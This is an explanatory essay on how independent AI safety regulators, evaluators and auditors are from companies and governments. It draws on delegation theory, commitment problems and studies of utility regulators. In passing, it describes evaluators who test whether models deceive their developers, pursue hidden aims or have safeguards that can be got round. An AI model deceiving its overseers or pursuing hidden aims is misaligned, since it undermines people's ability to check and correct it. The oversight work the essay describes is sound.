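# Independence of AI safety regulators and auditors from commercial and political pressure

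## Who checks the safety of AI, and what would make them independent?

In external oversight of AI safety, people outside an AI company check whether its models could cause serious harm and whether its precautions work. Most of this oversight concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testers check, for example, whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into computer networks without human help. The companies run such tests themselves, but they also earn money by releasing the models. Rishi Sunak, who set up a government testing institute as British prime minister, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", which is the usual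 reason given for outside checks.

Outside checkers differ mainly in their legal power and in what they measure a company against. A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to set, apply or enforce rules on companies. An *evaluator* is an outside body that tests AI models or reviews a company's safety evidence, with or without a legal mandate. An *auditor* is an outside body that checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and reports its opinion. A public body can be an evaluator without being a regulator, like the American and British testing institutes.

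### The bodies and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its red team, the staff who attack a model to find ways round its safeguards, reports the faults it finds to the developer, which tries to fix them. The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In the autumn of 2026 its name changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change came with an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The New York Times put the centre's budget for the year at about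 $10 million, roughly a ninth of AISI's at the exchange rate the paper used. Neither institute can compel a company to do anything. The American centre relies on voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced in May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI "is not a regulator", as British MPs wrote in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

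The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts the Commission appoints, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. The Act only recommends that large developers hire their own outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*; it does not require any company to do so.

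Private and nonprofit evaluators do much of the remaining checking. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, a British firm, looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or pursues hidden aims. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for examining how models behave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. None of them can compel a company to cooperate. They get access by invitation, under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and outcome of these assessments.

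Licensed AI auditors are still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want a profession of them, with deep access to confidential information, formal accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Fathom has pushed legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI companies against public safety goals. Such auditors would have only the power the law gave them, for instance through a rule that a company may not release a model without a favourable report. So far there is only a voluntary commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", in a White House document that the heads of six companies signed in September 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that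 the British MPs want to go further, with a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. About two weeks after the MPs' report appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named checks by independent experts among the guardrails he wants other countries to agree on, but in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* he asks the companies for openness and does not require it.

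### Independent of whom, in what, and by what means

Companies, governments and evaluators all call AI safety overseers "independent", usually without saying from whom. A body is independent of a particular party, in a particular decision, because of a particular arrangement. That party may be the company being tested, a minister, the legislators who vote on the budget, or the donors who fund a nonprofit. The decisions that matter most are what to examine, how to examine it, what to conclude and what to publish. Pairing the four sources of pressure with the four decisions gives sixteen questions to ask about any overseer, and a good answer to one does not imply a good answer to another.

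OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a standard for minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Nothing in NPR's account suggests that OpenAI interfered with the findings, but an evaluator with a fifth of that time will have fewer findings to report.

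The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier AI companies, distinguishes assessments that *confirm* a developer's own tests from assessments of *robustness*, in which the outside assessor chooses its own methods. An assessor doing confirmation work may re-run a test or judge whether it measures what it is meant to measure, but stays within the developer's framework, so both can miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

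*Editorial control* is the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes. It becomes a problem when it extends to the evaluator's conclusions, but some of it is hard to object to. A report that explained exactly how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may see a redacted version while boards and some regulators see the whole. AISI initially planned to publish selected results and withhold proprietary or security-sensitive details, according to techUK (2024), the trade association of British technology companies.

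A body's independence depends on appointment (who picks its head and who can dismiss them), money, access and law. Access gets less attention than money but may matter more in AI, because a tester without the model has almost nothing to test. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. In September, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. British ministers have never confirmed a general loss of access, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology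 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Nothing in these accounts points to a quarrel between AISI and the companies, or to pressure from London. A third party that neither funds AISI nor appoints its staff could still interrupt its work, because the companies gave it access voluntarily.

METR is close to financially independent of AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models. It takes no payment from the companies or their employees, apart from free use of some of their computing power, and it chooses its own research methods. METR acknowledges that its work with unreleased models and the free computing give it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". If METR published something that badly embarrassed a developer, the developer would have no fee to cut off, but it could offer its next model late or offer it to another evaluator.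 An outsider would struggle to tell that decision from ordinary scheduling. An evaluator can foresee this, so it can feel pressure without anyone making a threat. This incentive is not evidence that METR has ever softened a finding.

### What the word leaves out

*Formal independence* is protection written into law or contract, such as fixed terms of office, limits on dismissal and separate funding. *Independence in practice* is the degree to which a body actually makes decisions without bending to companies or politicians. A body can have either one without the other. AISI has very little formal independence. It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, who moved it there in July 2026 in a wider reorganisation described in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Yet it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested,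 according to The New York Times, which suggests that it doesn't bend to companies. Its independence from ministers is harder to judge, because the test would be whether it could publish a finding that ministers wanted to suppress. The American centre has given more cause for worry about political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

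*Capture*, a regulator's steady drift towards serving the interests of the industry it regulates, is slower than political interference and harder to see. It requires neither a bribe nor an order. CAISSI is not strictly a case of capture, because it has no rules to enforce and its closeness to industry is part of its mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government and lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. One can still doubt that the same office should be testing the industry's products for danger.

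Independence does not make an overseer competent, either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A tester free of all influence would have the same problem. Independence and competence also sometimes conflict. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, expects that the people with the right expertise will mostly have had some contact with the people they check. A strict ban on past ties to AI companies would make an overseer more independent, but it would also make qualified staff harder to recruit.

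An overseer accountable to nobody would be perfectly independent, but few people would want it deciding how much risk a whole country should run. The British MPs handle this by dividing the job. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society accepts, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the limits. The division is sensible, but a minister who dislikes the evidence may still find it easier to pressure the people producing it than to defend a looser limit in public.

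### Insulation or engagement

People who work on AI oversight disagree about how independent it should be. Brundage and colleagues want auditors "free from commercial or political influence". They argue that a developer has to judge whether a model is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position, and that internal safety teams come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Outside auditors help only if they are protected from the same pressure, so Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop a company shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, goes further. He told NPR that the companies "have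 all the bargaining power", and he thinks only a legal mandate for outside evaluation will change that.

Critics of insulation argue that it is fragile and can leave overseers ignorant. The politicians who grant a body its protections can usually take them away, and will be most tempted to when the body becomes inconvenient. The people who train a frontier model hold most of the knowledge of how it works, and the Frontier Model Forum argues on that basis that outside assessments complement internal safety work and cannot replace it. The critics' alternative is *stakeholder engagement*, which means giving companies, users, workers or public-interest groups a regular part in making or applying the rules. CAISSI already does a good deal of this. In November 2026 it invited public comment on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "uplift" is the extra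 ability a person gains from an AI model's help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and released a month earlier. AISI's red team also works with developers, who "actually strengthen their system with us", its leader told The New York Times, and a tester that kept its distance probably could not have helped them do so.

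Both camps have something to gain. The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies, and under its approach, developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more business if auditing became normal.

The camps are also closer together than their labels suggest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals and governance records and to interview staff, which is about as close as an outsider can get. The camps disagree partly about whether auditors should have a right to that access or rely on the companies' goodwill, and AISI's 17 days without it support the case for a right. The harder disagreement is about how years of working closely with companies affect the judgement of the people who check them. AISI is the oldest body of its kind, but at three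 years old it is too young to settle that question. Regulators of electricity, water and telephones have worked closely with the companies they oversee for decades.

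## Why would a government create a regulator it cannot control?

The politicians who set up regulators for electricity, water and telephones protected many of them from political control. A minister who does this can no longer set prices as she pleases, and it isn't obvious why she would want that. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) lists four common reasons: to make promises believable, to get expert knowledge, to spare legislators from writing detailed rules, and to shift the blame for unpopular decisions. The paper uses "non-majoritarian institutions" to mean public bodies that voters do not elect and elected officials do not directly manage, such as central banks, constitutional courts and many regulators.

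Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that governments now create independent regulators probably mainly because they need to make believable promises. This reason also depends most on the regulator's freedom to disobey, since a minister who only needs expert advice can get it from staff she controls.

### The commitment problem

The *commitment problem* is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-informed, far-sighted government that wants only what is best for society can have this problem.

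One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, but once houses are built, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but people know it will change its mind once there are houses to protect. They build, and the government pays for the levees. The country ends up with houses in the wrong place and a large bill, although the government made the best available choice at each step.

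Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment follows a simple rule:

unemployment = natural rate + k × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here k is a positive constant, and the natural rate is the level unemployment returns to when people have predicted inflation correctly. Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent and k is 0.5. If people expect inflation of 2 per cent and the government produces 4, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. But people who understand the government's temptation to do this will expect 4 per cent inflation, and unemployment will stay at 5. The government is left with higher inflation and no extra jobs. It would do better under a rule that forced it to keep prices stable.

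In both cases a policymaker treats what people have already done as fixed, although they did it because of what they expected her to do. This happens because nothing makes a future policymaker consider how her decision affects the people who anticipate it. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause.

### A power plant that nobody builds

Utilities have a severe form of this problem. A power plant or a water main is expensive and has no other use, and its customers are often the whole electorate. Majone writes that once a company has built it, politicians may be tempted to set prices too low to repay the investment.

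Suppose an investor can build a power plant for 100 and run it over its lifetime for another 20. Customers value the electricity at 180. The government promises to let the investor charge 130, which covers the running cost, repays the 100 and leaves a profit of 10.

| Outcome | Investor | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Plant built, promise kept | +10 | +50 |
| Plant built, price cut to running cost | −100 | +160 |
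| Plant not built | 0 | 0 |

Once the plant is built, the government can cut the price to 20. The company will keep the plant running, because closing it would not recover the 100. Customers gain 110 from the cut, and some of them vote for the government at the next election in return. The investor foresees this and doesn't build, so customers lose the 50 they would have gained from an honest deal.

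A partly believable promise doesn't help much. The investor expects to break even only if he thinks there is at least a 91 per cent chance (100 divided by 110) that the government will keep its word. The government could offer a higher price to make up for the risk. If the investor puts the chance at 70 per cent, he needs a price of about 163, so customers pay for the government's bad reputation. The higher price also gives the government more reason to cut it later. If he puts the chance below 62.5 per cent, no price that customers would accept is high enough.

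Now suppose the government lets a regulator set the price. The law requires the regulator to let companies recover their reasonable costs, and its head serves a fixed term and wins no votes by cutting bills. Ministers can still change the law or force the head out, but they must do so publicly and perhaps defend it in court. If the votes from a price cut are worth 30 to ministers and they would lose 50 by overruling the regulator, they leave the price alone. The investor builds, and customers get their 50. The government is better off because it has less power over the price. If an energy crisis just before an election raised the value of those votes to 70, ministers would overrule the regulator.

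American cities regulated their own utilities through the nineteenth century. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created utility commissions. Majone cites economic historians who think the states did this to stop cities from imposing rules so harsh that companies would no longer invest.

A regulator is only one way of making the promise believable. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many regulatory procedures could give satisfactory results, as long as something restrained arbitrary action by officials. *The Institutions of Regulation* draws the implication that the details of a pricing scheme matter mainly once a country has working limits on the regulator's discretion. In Britain those limits came largely from the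 courts. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, trace the commitment to the courts' habit of upholding contracts, which held even when regulators and officials changed. A government that copies the British regulator without such courts may gain much less credibility.

### Successors, blame and expertise

Politicians may also want to bind their successors. Moe points out in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* that no majority in a democracy can count on staying in power, so a group that has just won a policy has reason to protect it from the next majority. It can write detailed laws that fix the agency's task and procedures. It can also staff the agency with professionals, whose behaviour is easier to predict, and give them some autonomy.

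An agency that opponents cannot easily sabotage may also be unable to do its job well. de Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, doubts that uncertainty alone explains which groups accept this drawback. In his model, the answer depends on how many "veto points" a political system has, meaning places where someone can stop a change in the law. Only groups that expect to do badly in elections insulate their policies when there are many veto points. In systems with few, rival groups are most likely to cooperate when they are least sure who will win.

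A less flattering motive is avoiding blame. A legislator who leaves a decision to an agency can claim credit for the successes and denounce the failures. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) modelled how politicians choose what to delegate, and found that they delegate risky tasks and keep those that let them reward voters or attract campaign contributions. AI safety fits both descriptions, because a disaster could ruin the minister in charge and AI companies have a great deal of money to spend on politics. A politician following this logic might make an agency responsible for safety but keep the power to grant the permissions that companies value.

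The oldest and most respectable explanation is that governments need expertise. Majone finds this incomplete, since elected politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts when they need them. The need for expertise also doesn't explain why a regulator would be made independent. The British government, for example, created AISI as an expert body without giving up control of it.

None of these accounts fully explains why governments created independent agencies when they did. Europe had only a few in the early 1980s. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) links their later spread partly to privatisation and partly to governments' worries about their successors. But Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out that governments had credibility problems long before they began creating such agencies. Many European countries made their central banks independent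 in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low. Governments also copied one another, and professionals who stood to gain influence from independent agencies promoted them as good practice. So if a government has created an independent regulator, that is only weak evidence that it had a commitment problem, and even weaker evidence that the regulator solved it.

### Agents and trustees

Political scientists usually describe delegation as a relationship between a *principal*, who hands over a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out. The principal worries that the agent will pursue its own aims. She can write narrow instructions beforehand, or watch the agent and correct it afterwards. Thatcher and Stone Sweet define the agent's "zone of discretion" as the powers it receives minus the controls the principal keeps.

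An agent of this kind can't solve a commitment problem. If the government can correct the regulator whenever it dislikes a price, the investor must trust the government again. Majone therefore distinguishes the ordinary agent from the *trustee*, who receives broad authority to decide in the principal's place. A principal picks a trustee because the trustee will refuse some of her later requests. Alesina and Tabellini cite Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 argument that society gains from an independent central banker who dislikes inflation. Appointing such a banker means deliberately choosing someone who will disappoint the government. Majone's *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (2001) puts the fiduciary principle, the duty of a trustee, at the centre of how such bodies should work.

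The same body can be a trustee in some of its work and an agent in the rest. The European Commission acts as a trustee when it enforces the competition rules in the EU's founding treaty, because governments would have to change the treaty to overrule its policy. It is closer to an agent when it applies ordinary EU legislation. Most national regulators are closer to agents than their titles suggest. Thatcher and Stone Sweet note that legislators can reverse these regulators' decisions by ordinary law, that ministers can sometimes do so by simple order, and that governments and legislatures set the regulators' budgets every year.

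Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect governments that delegate to make a promise credible to keep few means of controlling the regulator later. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and was surprised to find that legal constraints on the Commission were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. This may weaken their argument less than it seems to, because a detailed law can make a promise more believable by binding the regulator to it, whereas a minister's power to intervene later makes the promise less believable. An AI regulator could likewise have very little choice about the limit it enforces and still be free to refuse a minister.

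### Waiving a safety limit

A government that sets an AI safety limit may be tempted to waive it because a release is valuable or a rival state is catching up. Suppose the government announces that no company may release a model if more than 10% of amateurs who use it complete a test task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. The numbers in this example are invented.

A company is training a model that will score 18. It can spend 10 on safeguards that lower the score to 8, but it must start a year before the release. Releasing the model on time is worth 50 to the country before subtracting the cost of safeguards and the expected harm, and 25 of that is the company's profit. The expected harm is 5 with the safeguards and 30 without them.

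If the company adds the safeguards, the country gains 35 (50 − 5 − 10). Suppose instead that the company does nothing and asks for a waiver on the release date, when it is too late to add them. The country gains 20 (50 − 30) if the government grants the waiver and nothing if it refuses, so a government that considers only this decision grants it. As in the flood plain example, the company expects this, so it skips the safeguards and saves its 10, and the country gains 20 instead of 35.

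The promise to refuse a waiver doesn't have to be as credible as the promise to an electricity investor. The company earns 15 if it adds the safeguards, 25 if it skips them and gets a waiver, and nothing if the government refuses. It will add them if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 40 per cent, which is the cost of the safeguards (10) divided by the profit at stake (25). When safeguards are cheap compared with the profit, even moderate doubt about getting a waiver should be enough to make the company add them.

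An independent regulator could create that doubt, because its duty would be to apply the limit regardless of the company's profits and the race. But if a company misjudged the regulator and submitted an unsafe model, ministers would have a respectable reason to step in, since the country would lose 20 if the model were refused. If ministers would lose 30 by overruling the regulator, they would let the refusal stand. If a rival state were close behind and the release were worth 100, they would gain 70 on balance from a waiver and would overrule the regulator. Legal protection of a given strength therefore stops waivers only when the gain from them is small, and the most capable models are the most likely to make that gain large.

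A government may also have good reasons to change a limit. New tests might show that the task is a poor guide to real danger, and a regulator should take them into account. A rough way to tell a revision from a breach is to ask what has changed since the limit was announced. New evidence about the danger is a reason to revise the limit for everyone, but changing it because one particular model has become more valuable to release is a breach, since the limit was meant to prevent exactly that.

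### Where the comparison with utilities fails

A safety score is harder to check than a price, which an investor can read off a bill, because the score depends on who the amateurs are, how long they have and which task they attempt. A regulator under pressure could keep the limit at 10 and lower the score from 18 to 9 by choosing less skilled amateurs. The AI system would then pass without anyone announcing a waiver. Majone wants the public to judge independent bodies by their results, which requires narrow and specific objectives. But the main result of a good AI safety regulator would be that disasters didn't happen, and a bad regulator could have the same record through luck.

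The companies' interests also differ. A broken promise harms an electricity investor, who can respond by not building, so the government soon suffers for its unreliability. An AI company benefits from a waiver, and its investors may put in more money if they expect the government to relax limits. The people who would suffer from an attack have no investment to withhold. In this respect AI companies resemble the people who build on the flood plain and want the levees. Kydland and Prescott observe that the houses go up unless a law forbids them. Builders have little reason to lobby for that law. An AI company that has already paid for safeguards is an exception, because a waiver for its competitor would put it at a disadvantage, so it has some reason to want a regulator that treats everyone alike.

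A national regulator also cannot make promises for a rival country. Majone describes a similar difficulty among European governments that agree to fine polluters. Each is tempted to be lenient with its own firms, and the others can't easily tell. Giving enforcement powers to the European Commission makes strict rules more believable. The EU AI Office, as part of the Commission, could play that role among EU members, but the United States and China have no such body in common.

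Governments therefore have a commitment problem with AI safety, but much less pressure to solve it than they had with utilities. Moe's account may be a better guide to when they will act. A majority that worries about AI and expects to lose the next election has a reason to make safety limits hard for its successors to undo. Such majorities are probably rare, because they must be strong enough to pass the law and pessimistic enough about their prospects to want it.

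### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Even if a regulator could make ministers keep their promises, one can object that unelected officials should not settle questions on which citizens disagree. John Locke wrote that a legislature gets its power from the people and cannot pass it on. Majone partly accepts this objection. He says elected politicians can hand over their powers but not their legitimacy, and he counts the loss of legitimacy as a drawback of delegation.

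He replies that delegation suits questions of efficiency, where a better answer can benefit nearly everyone, but not questions of redistribution, where one group gains at another's expense. When a regulator's decision affects other areas and brings values into conflict, he wants elected politicians to resolve the conflict. In other cases, an independent body can earn legitimacy by keeping to a narrow legal task, giving reasons for its decisions and submitting to court review.

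Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that moderate insulation can bring policy closer to what the majority wants. An elected politician nearly always wants policy that is stricter or looser than the majority does. As an invented example, suppose most voters want a strictness of 50, and power alternates between governments that want 30 and 70. An agency that obeys each government is always 20 away from the majority. An agency that moves only halfway from its current position to each new government's eventually alternates between about 43 and 57, which is only about 7 away. An agency with no political control could settle anywhere, so Stephenson defends only moderate insulation.

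Alesina and Tabellini offer a more detailed test. In their model, officials want to look competent to future employers, while politicians only need a result good enough for re-election. When results depend heavily on differences in ability, extra effort does less to change a politician's chance of re-election, so she makes less effort. Officials are therefore the better choice in the model for tasks that need unusual technical skill, and also for those that tempt governments to break promises or in which organised interests have a lot at stake. Politicians are the better choice where public preferences are unstable, where the losers need compensation, or where the decision affects other policies. Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model meets all three conditions for officials. It also meets at least two of those for politicians, because the public has hardly begun to form settled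 views on AI and a release can affect defence and jobs.

AI safety decisions are therefore partly technical and partly political. Measuring how much a model helps an amateur carry out an attack is technical work. Choosing how much risk to accept is a political question, and partly about redistribution, because the people who profit from a release are mostly not the people an attack would harm. Applying an agreed limit to a particular model is closer to technical work, and it is also when the temptation to waive the limit is strongest. There is a good case for having an independent regulator apply the limits, but a poor one for having it set them.

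Elected politicians would still need some way to overrule the regulator. Majone thinks this should be neither too easy nor too hard, and he criticises the European Central Bank's design because changing the bank's status generally requires every member state to agree to amend a treaty. He prefers the German procedure for mergers. When the Federal Cartel Office blocks one, the companies can appeal to the economics minister, who must weigh the office's findings against the benefits to the whole economy and obtain the opinion of a second independent body. Ministers have overruled the office, as they did over Daimler-Benz's merger with the aerospace company MBB, but they do so rarely and publicly. A similar procedure for AI would let a minister allow the release of a model that had failed its test, but the minister would have to do so publicly.

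Measuring a risk is hard to separate from deciding whether to accept it. In a talk that the European Commission recorded, Majone warned that scientists' own choices largely determine the later stages of a risk analysis, and that the Commission lacked the expertise to judge those choices. He preferred an agency whose head is responsible for both analysing and managing the risk. On that view, the British MPs' plan to have AISI supply the evidence and a separate regulator enforce the limits could leave it unclear who was responsible for a bad decision. Combining the two jobs would make the responsibility clear but give one unelected official more influence over how much risk the country runs.

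## Do independent utility and sector regulators produce better results?

Researchers can test the argument for independent regulators. If it is right, utilities should invest more when ministers do not control their prices, and a well-protected regulator should be tougher on the companies that ministers favour. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, point out that good results depend on several steps. The law has to protect the regulator, the protection has to change how the regulator behaves, and the new behaviour has to lead to better decisions and then to better results for the public. If a later step failed, even an excellent law could have no benefit.

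### How researchers score independence

Researchers compare regulators by scoring their legal protections. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built an index for this that several later studies use or adapt. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) applied it to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries and seven sectors, including electricity, telecommunications, medicines and food safety. His questionnaires to agency officials asked only about rules written in the statutes.

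The index has 21 questions in five groups. Each answer scores from 0 to 1, and each group counts for a fifth of the total. The regulator in this table is invented, but the scores for each answer are Gilardi's.

| Group | Answers (invented) | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Five-year term (0.60); one minister appoints (0); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post allowed (1); one renewal (0.50); no legal requirement that the head be independent (0) | 0.46 |
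| Board members | Same rules as for the head | 0.46 |
| Government and parliament | Law declares the agency independent (1); annual reports to government and to parliament, for information only (0.67 each); government can overturn decisions in limited cases (0.33) | 0.67 |
| Money and organisation | Government funding (0); agency and government control the budget together (0.33); agency decides its own structure and staffing (1 each) | 0.58 |
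| Powers | Agency shares its regulatory powers with the government (0.25) | 0.25 |

The average of the five groups is 0.48. If a new law let the minister dismiss the head and the whole board at will, but also gave the agency sole power over regulation, the loss of job security would lower the score by only 0.04 and the new power would add 0.15, so the score would rise to 0.59. Yet the commitment problem implies that this regulator would be much weaker, because a minister who disliked a decision could replace everyone who made it.

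Hanretty and Koop criticise the index for this kind of arbitrary weighting. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, they instead estimated the weights from data on 175 agencies worldwide, giving a question more weight when its answers tend to correlate with the answers to the others. They dropped four questions, including the one about sole power and the two about who appoints the head and the board. This is an improvement, but the weights reflect which protections legislators tend to write into the same law, and a protection that rarely appears alongside the others could still matter most in a crisis.

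Researchers disagree about how funding should count when scoring a regulator's independence. Gilardi gives full marks for funding to a regulator financed by industry fees and none to one financed by the government, because he measures only independence from politicians. Hanretty and Koop found that funding carried little weight in their model, and when they later scored competition authorities, government funding was associated with *more* legal independence. None of these scores accounts for the risk that a regulator will come to depend on the industry that funds it.

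In Gilardi's data, about a fifth of the cases scored zero for independence because a ministry did the regulating itself. The highest score was 0.83 and the average 0.41. Utility regulators were on average about twice as independent as regulators in "social" regulation, which covers matters such as health and safety. Gilardi thinks governments gave utility regulators more independence because they needed to reassure investors. Exceptions include the Swedish medicines regulator, which scored 0.69, compared with 0.44 for the Spanish electricity regulator. An AI safety regulator would do social regulation, where governments have mostly granted less independence.

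The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes a newer set of scores. *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, 2025) covers the independence, accountability and scope of action of 149 regulators of energy, communications, rail, air transport and water in 42 countries. The independence questions concern the regulator's staff, budget and relationship with the government, and the OECD uses them to look for undue influence from companies as well as politicians. It also tries to measure some of what happens in practice.

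Average independence scores barely changed between 2018 and 2023, rising from 4.11 to 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 6, according to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*. Energy and water regulators scored highest and did not change, while air transport regulators scored lowest, at 3.70. An independent panel helps choose the leaders of only 46 per cent of the regulators. In communications, governments nominate the leaders of 59 per cent of regulators without such a panel.

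### Does the law change how regulators behave?

Researchers cannot listen in on conversations between ministers and regulators, so they look at when agency heads leave. Hanretty and Koop collected the dates that 321 chief executives served at 87 agencies, in the same 17 countries and seven sectors that Gilardi studied. For each agency they calculated how often a new head took over within six months of a change of government, and how quickly heads turned over in general. Economists had developed both measures for central banks. At the average agency, a new head took over within six months after about 9 per cent of changes of government.

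In the cases behind these numbers, ministers rarely dismissed regulators outright. Some heads resigned after political quarrels, but by far the most common method was to wait until a term ended and appoint someone else. The Portuguese government, for example, did not reappoint the chairman of its competition authority after he had clashed with ministers over his tough treatment of former state-owned utilities. A rule against dismissal would not have helped him, but a longer, non-renewable term would at least have removed the threat of not being reappointed.

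Counting departures can miss political control, because an obedient head may keep the job for decades. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 people who had served 12 years or more. Eighteen of them ran agencies where no change of government had ever led to a new head within six months, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience either. The longest-serving, Valfrid Paulsson of the Swedish environmental agency, successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. This suggests that the long-serving heads were not simply obedient, but it doesn't cover heads who served a shorter term, such as five years, and gave ministers no reason to replace them.

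Hanretty and Koop combined the two measures into one score and compared it with each agency's legal protection. They found that agencies with stronger protection were more independent in practice, after adjusting for a country's size and wealth, the strength of its rule of law and the number of players who must agree before policy can change. The effect was modest. A typical difference in legal protection went with an increase of about 0.2 in the practical independence score, roughly a quarter of the typical difference in that score. A typical difference in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect.

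Hanretty and Koop give the example of the Greek financial markets regulator, whose whole board changed after the election of March 2004. To make it as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have to give it nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample and also become as law-abiding as Norway. They still think legal protection is worth having, because parliament can rewrite a statute in a few months and nobody knows how to improve a country's rule of law that quickly.

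Even this modest result depends on choices in the analysis. Without the adjustments, legal and practical independence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. When Hanretty and Koop counted new agency heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of the law fell just short of statistical significance.

A plausible reason for the missing correlation is that countries write strong laws when they expect trouble. Gilardi found that regulators have less legal protection in countries where many parties must agree before policy can change. Regulators there may not need it, since a single minister can do little to them. A comparison that ignores this would make the law look useless, because weakly protected regulators would be doing well in stable countries while strongly protected ones struggled elsewhere. The adjustments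 are therefore reasonable, but the result depends heavily on getting them right.

Martino Maggetti reached a less encouraging conclusion in 2007. As Hanretty and Koop report, he studied agencies in ten Western European countries and did not find that legal protection was an important cause of independence in practice. Independence depended instead on the agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators, and the number of players who can block a change of policy. Like Hanretty and Koop, Maggetti used departures of agency heads, counting those who left before completing two-thirds of their term. His measure correlated fairly well with their turnover rate (0.67), so the choice of measure alone probably doesn't explain the different conclusions. Both studies found that regulators are freer where political power is divided, but age made no difference in Hanretty and Koop's data.

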